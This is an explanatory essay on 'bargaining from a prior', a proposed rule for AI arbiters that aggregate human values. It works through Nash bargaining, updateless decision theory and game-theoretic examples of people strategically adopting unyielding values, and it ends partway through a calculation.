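# Bargaining from a prior as a defence against strategically adopted values

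## What does it mean for an AI to bargain from a prior?

Bargaining from a prior is a proposed rule for AI systems that settle disputes among people with conflicting values. An AI that follows the rule decides in advance how it will treat each set of values people might turn out to hold, taking into account how that decision will affect which values they adopt. The rule is meant as a defence against strategic value adoption, in which people actually change their values because they expect the change to get them a better deal.

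An AI that works for one person can try to find out what that person wants and do it, but one that works for a city, or for everybody, has to combine wishes that conflict. Whatever method it uses, people will care how it counts their wishes, and some will look for ways to make them count for more.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known account of what such an AI should aim at. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, means acting on what people would want if they knew what the AI knew, could think through all the arguments, and understood themselves better. Arbital's encyclopedia entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelves. The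 AI acts on the extrapolated wishes that nearly everyone shares and leaves people alone where those wishes vary widely, as they would over pizza toppings.

If most people care little about how the future treats animals and a few care enormously, an AI can't avoid taking a decision by doing nothing. For such cases, the Arbital entry borrows a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised it for a person torn between moral theories. A minority in this parliament can spend its limited influence on the question it cares about most. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), describes the resulting version of CEV, in which delegates for billions of extrapolated people bargain and vote on what the AI will do.

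Voting without bargaining can also fail badly. Cederborg's later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), considers an AI that must choose any option that beats every other option head to head. If a united 51 percent mildly prefers to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible, the AI does it. In a bargain, the 49 percent would at least have something to trade.

### Dividing one unit

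A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes that the parties could reach together, with a number for what each outcome is worth to each party, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no bargain. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For two parties, with u for what an outcome is worth to each and d for what each gets without a deal, it maximises

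(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

over the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than no deal. *unpacking geometric rationality* breaks this into steps: each party works out the best it could get alone, throws away every joint outcome that falls short of that, and scores the remaining ones by how far they exceed it.

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide one unit of a resource. Each values a share in proportion to its size, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Ana receives x, Ben receives 1 − x, and the product of their gains is x(1 − x). A split of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.21, and a split of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.24. An even split gives the maximum, 0.25, so the solution is 0.5 each.

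The even split depends on the disagreement point. If Ana could secure 0.2 without Ben, the product would become (x − 0.2)(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.6. Ana and Ben would each gain 0.4 compared with no deal, but Ana would end up with 0.6 and Ben with 0.4.

If Ana multiplies all her numbers by ten to show how strongly she feels, every product grows tenfold, so the same division still has the largest product. The result does depend on how she values a compromise relative to getting everything. Intransigent values, under which any compromise short of a fixed demand is worth little or nothing, change which division has the largest product.

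Delegates in the parliamentary version of CEV negotiate as though a random draw would settle the vote, so the draw is their disagreement point. Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous leverage to anyone whose values are bad enough for everyone else, even a small minority. Yudkowsky conceded the point in a 2023 note on the Arbital page, with a numerical example. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create hell for all the others, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 percent all want heaven, the draw is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise of no hell.

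Cederborg and Yudkowsky both stipulate that the extremists are sincere. Cederborg calls his fanatics' position "non strategic", and Yudkowsky's note excludes people who hold such preferences as a negotiating tactic. These genuine holders would keep their values even if the values brought them no advantage in the bargain. But a procedure based only on present values would give the same advantage to a strategic adopter, someone who took on intransigent values because they expected the procedure to reward them. People who know how the procedure works therefore have a reason to become extreme.

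### Choosing before the coin lands

The proposed remedy comes from decision theory. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to possibilities before learning certain facts. A policy is a rule, set in advance, for how to respond to each possible observation. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, then follows it whatever it later observes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed this idea into updateless decision theory (UDT).

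The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In this one-time game, Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid the $100 on tails.

Someone who decides after seeing the coin land tails keeps their money, because paying would only lose them $100. Someone who chooses a policy before the toss compares the expected value of two rules. "Pay if the coin lands tails" is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while "never pay" is worth $0, so they choose the first rule. Whether a person pays therefore depends on how they choose, even if their desire for money is the same in both cases.

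Nesov notes that anyone who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. If the coin then landed tails, paying would cost them less than refusing. An updateless agent would pay without a contract, because paying on tails is part of the policy that was best before the coin was tossed.

Not everyone accepts that paying is rational. In the discussion under Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one commenter pointed out that an agent following "sophisticated choice", the standard philosophical theory of planning over time, would refuse to pay without any inconsistency, because it would foresee its own refusal and so never plan to pay. Dai replied that such an agent, given the chance before the toss, would rewrite itself into one that pays. That explains why someone might want to build an updateless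 AI, but it doesn't show that a person who has already seen tails made a mistake by keeping the $100.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considers a more uncomfortable version in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), in which Omega keeps asking for $100 based on a single coin toss. A UDT agent keeps paying forever, for the benefit of a heads world that it knows did not happen. An AI that bargained this way would likewise keep giving weight to possibilities that its own evidence had ruled out.

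The best policy also depends on the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you expect to meet exactly one of the two, and p is the probability that it is No-mega. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p passes about 0.33. Two careful people who estimate p differently could therefore commit to opposite policies, even if both calculate correctly.

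### Updateless agents still learn

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent refuses to learn or is afraid of information. On his account, learning means reacting to new information in the way your past self would have wanted, and an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything. Soto agreed, and said he had caricatured the position for illustration.

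An updateless agent still uses what it observes. Suppose that, in Nesov's game, Omega also offers $10 to anyone who correctly names the side that came up. Naming the side you see earns $10 for certain, while always answering "heads" earns $5 on average. Reporting what it sees is therefore the best policy by the prior, so the agent does that, and it still hands over the $100 on tails.

Soto kept a trade-off from his original argument. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but this can also expose it to anyone who can influence that information. For an AI that divides things among people, the relevant information is what those people value. The AI has to respond to their values to serve them, but they can change those values.

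### Lying, committing and changing

Ana has at least three ways to press for more than half of the unit, and they call for different countermeasures.

She can lie by telling the AI that a compromise is worthless to her when she would be happy with half. Her values stay the same, and only her report of them is false.

Ana can bind herself to a demand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make credible commitments before the bargaining starts, for example never to accept less than 50 percent. If Alice then locks in a demand for 50 percent and Bob locks in a demand for 70, they can't both be satisfied, and each gets only what they can get without a deal. A party can do this without lying, since the commitment only works if the other side knows about it, and without changing its values. Ana might bind herself to reject 0.4 while still preferring 0.4 to nothing.

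Or Ana can really change what she values. She might join a movement that treats half-measures as betrayal, and after some years sincerely see no value in getting half. If she were an AI, she might edit her own goals. Either way, she is then a strategic adopter. When the AI asks what a compromise is worth to her, she truthfully answers "almost nothing".

Lie detection compares what someone says with what they value, so it can catch only the first of these acts. Even a perfect mind-reader would find no gap between Ana's report and her values after she has changed them. Commitments most affect a representative AI, which bargains for one party and needs the other side's consent. An arbiter AI, which can impose a division on all parties, could disregard Ana's vow and divide the unit according to what she actually values. It can't disregard her adopted values in the same way, because those are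 now the values that go into the Nash product.

Extrapolation might undo some of Ana's adopted values, if she would drop them after hearing all the arguments, but it won't reliably undo them all. A convert can reflect for a long time and still be glad of the conversion. At the time of bargaining, Ana may differ from someone who has held the same values since childhood only in how she came to hold them and in what she would have valued if nobody had rewarded those values.

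### The proposed defence

No single paper appears to set out a defence against strategically adopted values for AIs that combine many people's values, but parts of one exist. The idea of choosing a policy by a prior comes from UDT. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) combines it with the Nash bargaining solution, but the parties to the bargain are competing hypotheses about what humans value, and the paper does not address strategic changes of value. Another part is in the Arbital entry, which suggests letting the people who contributed to a CEV project approve or reject the result. It instructs the AI to delete any worry about that check from the people it extrapolates, so that the prospect of a veto can't shape what they appear to want. This removes a strategic motive from people's extrapolated wishes, but it protects a yes-or-no vote and does not address how to divide a surplus.

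The AI chooses its bargaining policy using a prior over what each party might value, as if it had not yet learned what they value now, and it takes into account how each policy would affect the values people adopt. It still learns people's values and uses them to serve people better, but changing one's values after a cut-off date does not improve one's bargaining position, so anyone who expects this has one less reason to become intransigent.

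Bargaining from a prior faces three difficulties. People may strategically adopt values before the cut-off date, which invites a commitment race, where each party gains by binding itself before the others and all of them bind themselves too early. Two AIs that bargain from different priors may arrive with incompatible policies and lose a deal that both sides wanted. Somebody also has to choose the prior, and the parties have strong reason to fight over it because it affects how much each of them gets.

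## Why does adopting unyielding values pay when the AI bargains with the values it finds?

Ana and Ben each get half of the unit under their original values. Suppose that before the AI examines anyone's values, Ben joins a movement and comes to see every share below 0.8 as worthless. He still values shares of 0.8 or more exactly as before.

If Ben receives less than 0.8, his gain is now zero, and so is the product of the two gains. Giving him 0.8 and Ana 0.2 makes the product 0.16, while 0.9 and 0.1 makes it 0.09, so the AI chooses the first split. Ben preferred 0.8 to 0.5 even before he converted, so he had a reason to convert. Ana's values haven't changed, and she loses 0.3 because she is still willing to accept 0.2.

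Ana could convert too. Two demands for 0.8 add up to 1.6, so every division leaves at least one of them with a share they consider worthless. The product is then zero for every division, so the formula no longer favours any of them. Suppose the AI treats this as a failure to agree, and both get nothing.

### A game of Chicken

Measured by the values they started with, Ana and Ben face these payoffs (Ana's first):

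| | Ben keeps his values | Ben adopts the 0.8 demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps her values** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Ana adopts the 0.8 demand** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Ben does better by converting if he expects Ana to keep her values, and by keeping his own values and taking 0.2 if he expects her to convert. There are two stable outcomes in which exactly one of them converts, but the game doesn't determine which one.

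In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each converts with a probability q that makes the other indifferent between converting and not. If Ana converts with probability q, Ben expects 0.8(1 − q) from converting and 0.5(1 − q) + 0.2q from keeping his values. These are equal when q = 0.6. The deal collapses if both convert, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Each expects 0.32, compared with 0.5 if neither could change their values.

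An arbiter AI might try to soften the collapse by splitting evenly whenever both parties have converted, which would give each 0.5 by their original values. But converting would then be the better choice whatever the other party did, because it would earn 0.8 instead of 0.5 against someone who kept their values, and 0.5 instead of 0.2 against a convert. Any fallback worth more than 0.2 to each has this effect. Both would convert, and the AI would give each of them a share they no longer wanted.

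Larger demands make both conversion and collapse more likely. With a demand of d instead of 0.8, the same calculation gives q = 2d − 1 and an expected payoff of 2d(1 − d). If the demand is 0.6, each person converts with probability 0.2 and the deal collapses 4 percent of the time. If it is 0.9, those figures rise to 0.8 and 64 percent. Conversion becomes more likely because a larger demand offers more to a person who converts alone and leaves less for the one who gives way.

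Toughness doesn't always end this badly. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), two players each choose how tough to be, and being tougher always brings some risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split. Ben, however, is certain to get 0.8 by converting if Ana keeps her values, so only the chance that she has converted too can deter him.

### Smaller changes of value

Ben can gain without becoming a fanatic. Suppose that Ana and Ben each value a share s at √s, so that a quarter of the unit is worth half as much to them as the whole. Most people's enjoyment of money levels off in a similar way. The Nash solution is still an even split, because the two value shares alike. If Ben alone comes to value shares in proportion to their size, the AI maximises √x × (1 − x), where x is Ana's share. The maximum is at x = 1/3, so Ben gets two thirds.

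Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same numbers in an example where the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. He also tries another well-known rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the best it could hope for. Under that rule, the party with proportional values gets about 0.62, so changing the formula reduces the reward but doesn't remove it.

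Economists have mostly studied this as a form of lying. Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) considers two people who report their utility functions to someone applying the Nash solution. According to Kıbrıs's summary, each does best, whatever the other claims, to report the least concave utility function that fits their ranking of outcomes. In other words, they claim that their satisfaction levels off as little as possible. With a single good, both claim to value shares in proportion to size, and they split it equally. Yakar Kannai had found a similar result for several goods in 1977.

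Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, let people also misreport which goods they prefer. He showed that one possible result of this misreporting is the allocation they would reach if they started with equal budgets and traded at market prices according to their true preferences.

The arithmetic is the same if Ben really changes his values, because the AI puts the same numbers into the formula. In Crawford and Varian's result and Sobel's, everyone exaggerates and they end up with something fairly even. This is less reassuring than it might seem, because both results assume that people can claim only values with constant or diminishing returns. The 0.8 demand doesn't fit that assumption, since going from 0.79 to 0.8 is worth more to the converted Ben than everything before it.

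Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, dropped the restriction. He found many equilibria instead of one, and an advantage for whoever can commit to a claim first. When the claims are so incompatible that the set of possible payoffs is no longer convex, a coin toss in his model decides who gets everything.

In the 0.8 example, lotteries of this kind would remove Ben's gain from converting. The AI could maximise the Nash product by giving Ben 0.8 with probability 0.625 and otherwise giving Ana the whole unit. Ana would expect 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5, and Ben's expected share would also be 0.5, so he would have gained nothing by his original values. A general property, which Gómez uses and credits to Sobel, explains why. When lotteries are available, the Nash solution gives each party at least half of what having everything would be worth to them. If Ana values shares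 in proportion to size, she can expect at least 0.5, however extreme Ben becomes.

The 0.8 example therefore applies only to an AI that picks a definite division. Allowing lotteries would not remove the incentive in general, though. If Ana values a share at its square root, a quarter of the unit is worth half as much to her as the whole. Ben would then get two thirds with proportional values. If he instead adopts values under which half the unit is worth about 29 percent of the whole and three quarters is worth 50 percent, the AI gives him 0.75 without drawing lots. Ben might also come to reject gambling itself, as people sometimes do with things they hold sacred. Kıbrıs notes that the standard theory assumes people value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. The theory would not apply to someone who considered any gamble with a holy place worthless.

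### Pretending to be obstinate

A person can also benefit from unyielding values by pretending to have them, if others can't tell the difference. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model two people dividing a surplus when each might be obstinate. An obstinate person always demands the same share and refuses anything less. An ordinary person would compromise but can imitate an obstinate one. If their demands add up to more than the surplus, each waits for the other to give in.

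Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, explain why ordinary people can't all refrain from imitating obstinate ones. If they did, only obstinate people would make extreme demands, so an ordinary opponent would give in to anyone who made one. An ordinary person could then make the same demand and get it.

Waiting can destroy much of a deal's value. Suppose Ana and Ben both demand 0.8 and a deal loses 10 percent of its value with each year of delay. Giving in now is worth 0.2 to Ben, so he loses about 0.02 by waiting a year. He would gain an extra 0.6 if Ana gave in instead, so he is willing to wait only if the chance of that is at least about one in thirty each year. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, ordinary bargainers give in at that slow rate. If 0.8 is the only obstinate demand and both sides are equally likely to be obstinate,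 an ordinary bargainer expects just 0.2, the same as from giving in at the start.

Abreu and Gul also show that if stubborn people are very rare and come with a wide range of demands, the delay vanishes and the more patient party gets more. But their stubborn people can't choose what to demand, and someone who adopts unyielding values on purpose might well choose carefully. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2025), the stubborn party chooses its initial demand. Any feasible payoff can then arise in equilibrium when stubborn people are rare, while the parties either agree at once or face long delays when stubborn people are common.

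An AI that read people's values accurately would put an end to imitation, but Ben could still gain by acquiring unyielding values for real.

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that obstinacy can lose its effect when each party would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand. Ordinary bargainers then reveal as soon as possible that they are willing to compromise. If Ana could get 0.3 elsewhere, she would refuse the 0.2 left by Ben's demand for 0.8, and Ben would get only his own outside option.

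But Ben could still demand slightly less than 0.7. As Heggedal and colleagues point out about imitation, outside options deter people from imitating demands that would drive the other party away, but not from imitating milder ones. Ana's outside option also deters Ben from converting only if he knows about it beforehand, because a real convert no longer wants the compromise, whereas an imitator can drop the act when Ana starts to leave. And Ana may have no outside option if an arbiter AI divides everything there is.

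Heggedal and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory. Their subjects bargained over a sum that shrank by 10 percent each round, sometimes against robots that always demanded 70 percent. In some sessions, either side could walk away with a third. When subjects knew that robots were among them, this option sharply reduced both imitation and delay. Without robots, it reduced delay but had no measurable effect on imitation. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a shared belief about what an obstinate person would demand.

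Outside options did not make the bargaining more efficient overall. Some subjects gave up money by walking out on offers they considered unfair, and others kept making aggressive demands even in later games. So an exit may not make real people reasonable, although a laboratory game over small sums can't show how they would behave for much higher stakes.

### Leverage from wanting others to suffer

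Ben's new values concern only his own share. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg considers people whose values are about hurting others. He criticizes the random draw used as the disagreement point in the parliamentary version of CEV.

A tiny group of fanatics in this parliament wants the AI to punish everyone else as harshly as possible. Their delegates would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment in return for a lesser punishment that was nearly certain. The other delegates agree, because they would rather accept the lesser punishment than run even a small risk of the maximum one. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

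In Yudkowsky's illustration, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, just above the 99 times at which the majority would surrender everything. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the draw would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, and the majority would accept a certain punishment of up to nine times the value of heaven to avoid it. If only one person in a million were a fanatic, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good for the majority to surrender everything, but a sufficiently inventive AI might be able to think of a hell that bad.

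These fanatics really do hold their preferences. Could a group acquire such preferences on purpose, and would it gain by doing so? *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raises the possibility of blackmail between delegates, but a blackmailer need not want to carry out the threat.

Suppose a group with 1 percent of the delegates wants to own the whole future. This gives it little leverage, because everyone else would get nothing only if its delegate won the draw, so the draw is still worth 0.99 to them. To gain leverage, the group has to want something worse for other people than losing everything. If its members came to like hell for others slightly better than owning the future, the draw would be worth −0.01 to the other 99 percent, who would hand over the future to avoid it. The group would accept, because it prefers certain ownership to a 1 percent chance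 of hell. Its members would get what they originally wanted without risking the hell, because the delegates only bargain as if there would be a draw. If two groups did this, they would be in much the same position as Ana and Ben, since the future can't go to both of them.

Yudkowsky responded by rejecting the random draw as a starting point for the negotiation. Cederborg suggests instead that the AI ignore a preference about a person unless it is a concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI taking it into account. Either change would take away the hell-lovers' leverage, but it would not stop Ben, who threatens nobody and whose disagreement point is zero.

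### Can people change their values on purpose?

So far Ben has changed his values at will, which people can't do. If someone is offered a fortune to find half a cake worthless, they can say that they do, but they will probably still want it.

But people can put themselves in situations that are likely to change them. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to act like believers, going to mass and taking holy water, until they believed. Ben might similarly make public vows, spend his time with people who despise compromise, and stop seeing friends who would laugh at his vows. This could take years, and it might fail.

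Ben's values before he converts also have to favour the result. If he now wants the resource for his family and the movement teaches him to spend it on temples, a share of 0.8 for his future self may be worth very little to him today. Converting benefits him only if it changes what he will settle for but leaves how he would use his share much the same, and most real conversions change both.

Smaller changes in values are more plausible. A person who wants money for their own comfort soon has enough, while someone devoted to a cause that can absorb any amount values each additional unit almost as much as the last. Taking up such a cause would move Ben from something like square-root values towards proportional ones. People often take up such causes for good reasons, and a few more might do so if they knew that an AI would reward it.

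The difficulty of changing one's values protects both parties. Suppose that adopting the 0.8 demand reduces a party's payoff by k, in the same units as the shares. Each party then converts with probability 0.6 − 2k. If k is 0.1, this probability falls to 0.4, the chance of a collapse falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and each party's expected payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.38. If k is 0.3 or more, neither party has any reason to convert.

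Groups may find it easier than individuals to adopt unyielding values, because nobody in a group has to change their own mind. Parents who would privately accept half of a disputed territory can bring up their children to believe that it is indivisible. The children hold that belief sincerely and did not adopt it to gain an advantage, even if the community taught it to them for that reason. This takes a generation, so it is of little use to a group that expects the AI to divide things next year.

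A movement can shift to more extreme values faster by expelling its moderates and recruiting zealots, because nobody has to change their views. This works if the AI bargains with each movement as a single party. It has much less effect if every person has a delegate, because the moderates are still represented after they leave.

Unyielding values might even spread without anyone planning it, since groups that hold them can grow if they get more resources. Heggedal and colleagues cite a related result from Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*. Evolutionary pressure doesn't eliminate obstinate bargainers if calculating a strategy lowers a bargainer's payoff even slightly and some obstinate bargainers make demands that are compatible with each other.

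Designing a successor AI could be the easiest way to adopt unyielding values. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) discusses bargaining through an agent as a way for people to bind themselves. An arbiter could disregard an AI agent's refusal to accept anything below 0.8, just as it could disregard a vow, but it couldn't do so if the AI were a party in its own right, with values that counted in the bargain. Developers can't yet give an AI exactly the values they intend. If they learn to, a group could write the 0.8 demand into its successor with almost no effort, and if two rival groups could both do so, the chance of a collapse would again be close to 0.36.

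## How would bargaining from a prior remove the reward?

Ben converts to more demanding values because he expects Ana's AI to give way. Suppose the AI treats whatever values it finds as fixed, and Ben now thinks any share below 0.8 is worthless. Ana gets 0.2 if the AI accepts his demand and nothing if it refuses, so it accepts. Proof that Ben converted last year purely to get the 0.8 would make no difference, because he still won't take less today.

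*The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about agents that rush to make commitments before others do, describes the same weakness. An agent that always picks the action with the best consequences is "cravenly submissive" to any commitment it knows about when it chooses, and it gives in to strategically adopted values in the same way.

A year earlier, before Ben made up his mind, the same AI would have seen the value of a reputation for refusing. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories lead to the same reversal over paying Omega. An AI that bargains from a prior makes the earlier calculation and sticks to it.

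### Choosing the policy

The AI begins by listing its possible policies. Suppose it can find that Ben has either ordinary values or the 0.8 demand, and can respond with an offer of 0.5 or 0.8. That makes four policies, two of which matter here. "Refusing" offers Ben 0.5 whatever his values are. "Conceding" offers him 0.8 if he has the 0.8 demand and 0.5 if he doesn't. The other two policies offer 0.8 to an ordinary Ben, and neither ever does better than the better of refusing and conceding.

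The AI then predicts who would adopt the demand under each policy. Let q be the prior probability that Ben is a genuine holder, who would demand 0.8 in any case. Assume that an ordinary Ben adopts the demand if the AI's policy is to concede and keeps his own values if its policy is to refuse. Every Ben the AI meets will then demand 0.8 under the conceding policy, but only genuine holders will under the refusing policy.

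Next, the AI scores each policy by averaging over the two possible Bens, weighted by the prior, and judging each Ben's result by his original values. If an ordinary Ben adopts the demand and gets 0.8, the AI counts that as 0.8, its value to him before he converted. Otherwise the policy would get credit for satisfying a demand it had produced.

Finally, the AI follows the policy with the best score, whichever Ben it turns out to face.

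McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the general form of this procedure. For every rule f that maps inputs to outputs, the AI computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, U(E) is how good a history is, and M(f, E) is how likely it is if the AI implements f. It picks the rule with the highest total and from then on only looks up what the rule prescribes. The defence against strategic value adoption depends on M. Because Ben responds to the policy, the chance of meeting an intransigent Ben differs from rule to rule, and an AI that treated this chance as fixed would miss the whole effect.

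A comment under Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, puts the idea more simply. The AI does what its creator would have wanted if the creator could have written a giant lookup table with the best output for every input. One line of that table covers the case where Ben will accept nothing below 0.8. The creator has to fill in that line knowing that Ben may read it before he decides whether to join the movement.

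### A representative that needs Ben's consent

Suppose the AI represents Ana, and Ben can turn down its offer. If it concedes, every Ben demands 0.8 and Ana gets 0.2. If it refuses, an ordinary Ben accepts the even split and a genuine holder walks away, so Ana expects 0.5(1 − q). Refusing is better when

0.5(1 − q) > 0.2

which means when q is below 0.6. If one Ben in ten is a genuine holder, Ana expects 0.45 from refusing, more than twice what she would get from conceding.

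When the policy works, though, the AI has to refuse only where refusing does no good. No ordinary Ben adopts the demand under this policy, so any intransigent Ben the AI meets must be a genuine holder, who will never accept 0.5. The AI still refuses, even though it knows this and knows that Ana would get 0.2 if it gave in. This is the same sacrifice as handing Omega the $100 after the coin has landed tails. According to the AI Alignment Forum's description, agents that follow updateless theories similarly refuse bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing.

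Ana might not accept this, because once her representative has met a genuine holder, she and Ben would both prefer the 0.2 and 0.8 division to no deal. If she can overrule the AI then, Ben can count on her to do it, and conversion benefits him again. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) describe a similar problem in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*. They give an example of a rule that is efficient, even allowing for people's incentives, but that everyone affected may still reject. They call a rule durable if it can resist such a unanimous rejection. Ana's representative protects her only if she can't change its instructions after it meets Ben, which is a lot to ask of a client.

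### An arbiter that can impose a division

An arbiter doesn't need Ben's consent, so it can impose 0.5 each on any Ben. It also has to consider both Ben's and Ana's interests. Suppose it uses the prior to calculate each party's expected payoff under each policy, then picks the policy with the larger product of the two payoffs. A genuine holder who gets his 0.8 counts as having 1, since he has everything he demanded.

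If the arbiter refuses, Ana gets 0.5. Ben gets 0.5 if he is ordinary and nothing he values if he is a genuine holder, so he expects 0.5(1 − q). The product is 0.25(1 − q).

If it concedes, Ana gets 0.2. Ben gets 0.8 if he is ordinary and 1 if he is a genuine holder, so he expects 0.8(1 − q) + q = 0.8 + 0.2q. The product of Ana's payoff and Ben's expected payoff is 0.16 + 0.04q.

Refusing has the larger product when 0.09 is greater than 0.29q, that is, when q is below about 0.31. This threshold and the representative's 0.6 both follow from the numbers chosen for Ana and Ben, and nobody appears to have published either.

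| Prior share of genuine holders (q) | Representative refuses: Ana's share | Representative concedes: Ana's share | Arbiter refuses: product | Arbiter concedes: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.164 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.180 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.188 |

The arbiter concedes sooner than Ana's representative because it treats the loss to someone who genuinely holds their values as a reason not to refuse. The representative cares about that loss only because it means Ana loses a deal. At q = 0.5, the representative would refuse Ben, but the arbiter would give him what he wants.

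The defence therefore works only where genuine holders are rare enough. Above the threshold, the AI concedes to everyone with the demand, so every ordinary Ben has a reason to adopt it, and Ana ends up with 0.2, the same as with an AI that doesn't use a prior. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who sets q.

The arbiter's threshold is also sensitive to details that look minor. It rises to 0.36 if a satisfied genuine holder counts as 0.8 instead of 1. Rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change the outcome of an ordinary Nash bargain, but here the arbiter averages over two possible Bens before it multiplies, so it needs to know how their satisfaction compares. The threshold rises to about 0.53 if the arbiter gives Ana the whole unit when it meets a genuine holder, instead of giving half to someone who doesn't want it.

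The size of the demand matters even more. The representative should refuse a demand of d when q is below 2d − 1, which is 0.8 for a demand of 0.9 but only 0.2 for a demand of 0.6. The arbiter's thresholds for the same two demands are about 0.62 and 0.02, so it would give in to a demand for 0.6 even if only one Ben in forty held it sincerely. Somebody who wanted to exploit the arbiter would do best to adopt a moderate demand, preferably one that many people already hold.

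### When people don't respond as predicted

These thresholds assume that every ordinary Ben foresees the AI's policy and responds to it perfectly. Some won't, perhaps because they have never heard of the policy or don't believe that the AI will stick to it.

Suppose a share r of ordinary Bens adopts the demand even though the AI refuses. Ana's representative then reaches a deal only with the others, and she expects 0.5(1 − q)(1 − r). It should refuse only when

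(1 − q)(1 − r) > 0.4

If q is 0.2 and three in ten ordinary Bens adopt the demand anyway, the left side is 0.56 and refusing is still better. If half of them adopt it anyway, the two policies are equally good. Even with no genuine holders, refusing is a mistake if more than 60 percent of people will adopt the demand whatever the AI does. So a secret policy would be almost useless, because it can't deter people who don't know about it.

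For an arbiter, r makes no difference to the score. The arbiter can impose 0.5 on these adopters, and by their original values they have received 0.5. The adopters would disagree with that valuation, because they now consider what they received worthless.

The assumption about conceding can also fail, because changing one's values is hard and many people wouldn't do it for an extra 0.3 of a unit. Suppose only a share *a* of ordinary Bens would adopt the demand if the AI conceded, and none would if it refused. Refusing is then better for Ana only when *a* is greater than 2*q* / (3(1 − *q*)). That threshold is about 7 percent of ordinary Bens when *q* is 0.1 and about 29 percent when *q* is 0.3. If nobody can change their values, refusing deters nobody and only loses Ana her deals with genuine holders.

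An AI could easily overestimate how many people would adopt values for gain, and it would then refuse sincere people in order to deter a very small number of schemers. How common such schemers would be has to be estimated from evidence about people, because it can't be derived from decision theory.

### The genuine holder's complaint

Below the threshold, the defence harms people who hold their values sincerely. Suppose Ben's family has taught for three hundred years that nobody may divide a certain valley, and he would believe it even if no AI had ever existed. He hasn't lied, threatened anyone or changed his mind to get a better deal. The AI still leaves him with nothing he values, because other people in his position would have adopted his beliefs if it had treated him better. It does this even where the policy has deterred everyone else and it therefore knows that he is sincere.

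This resembles a familiar objection to punishing innocent people to deter crime. Ben can reasonably say that how he is treated should depend on him, and that he isn't responsible for what an imaginary, ordinary version of himself would have done.

The best reply is that people who didn't yet know what values they would have might choose this policy for themselves. This works only if the risk runs both ways. When Ben alone can have the demand, he expects more from conceding than from refusing at any q, so he would never agree to refusal in advance. But suppose Ana may be a genuine holder too, with the same probability, and that either of them can convert. Conceding then brings back the game of Chicken. As long as q is below 0.6, ordinary people convert until each side has a 0.6 chance of facing an intransigent opponent. An ordinary person expects 0.32. A genuine holder succeeds only when the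 other side gives way, so expects 0.4. Somebody who doesn't know which they will be expects

0.32(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.32 + 0.08q

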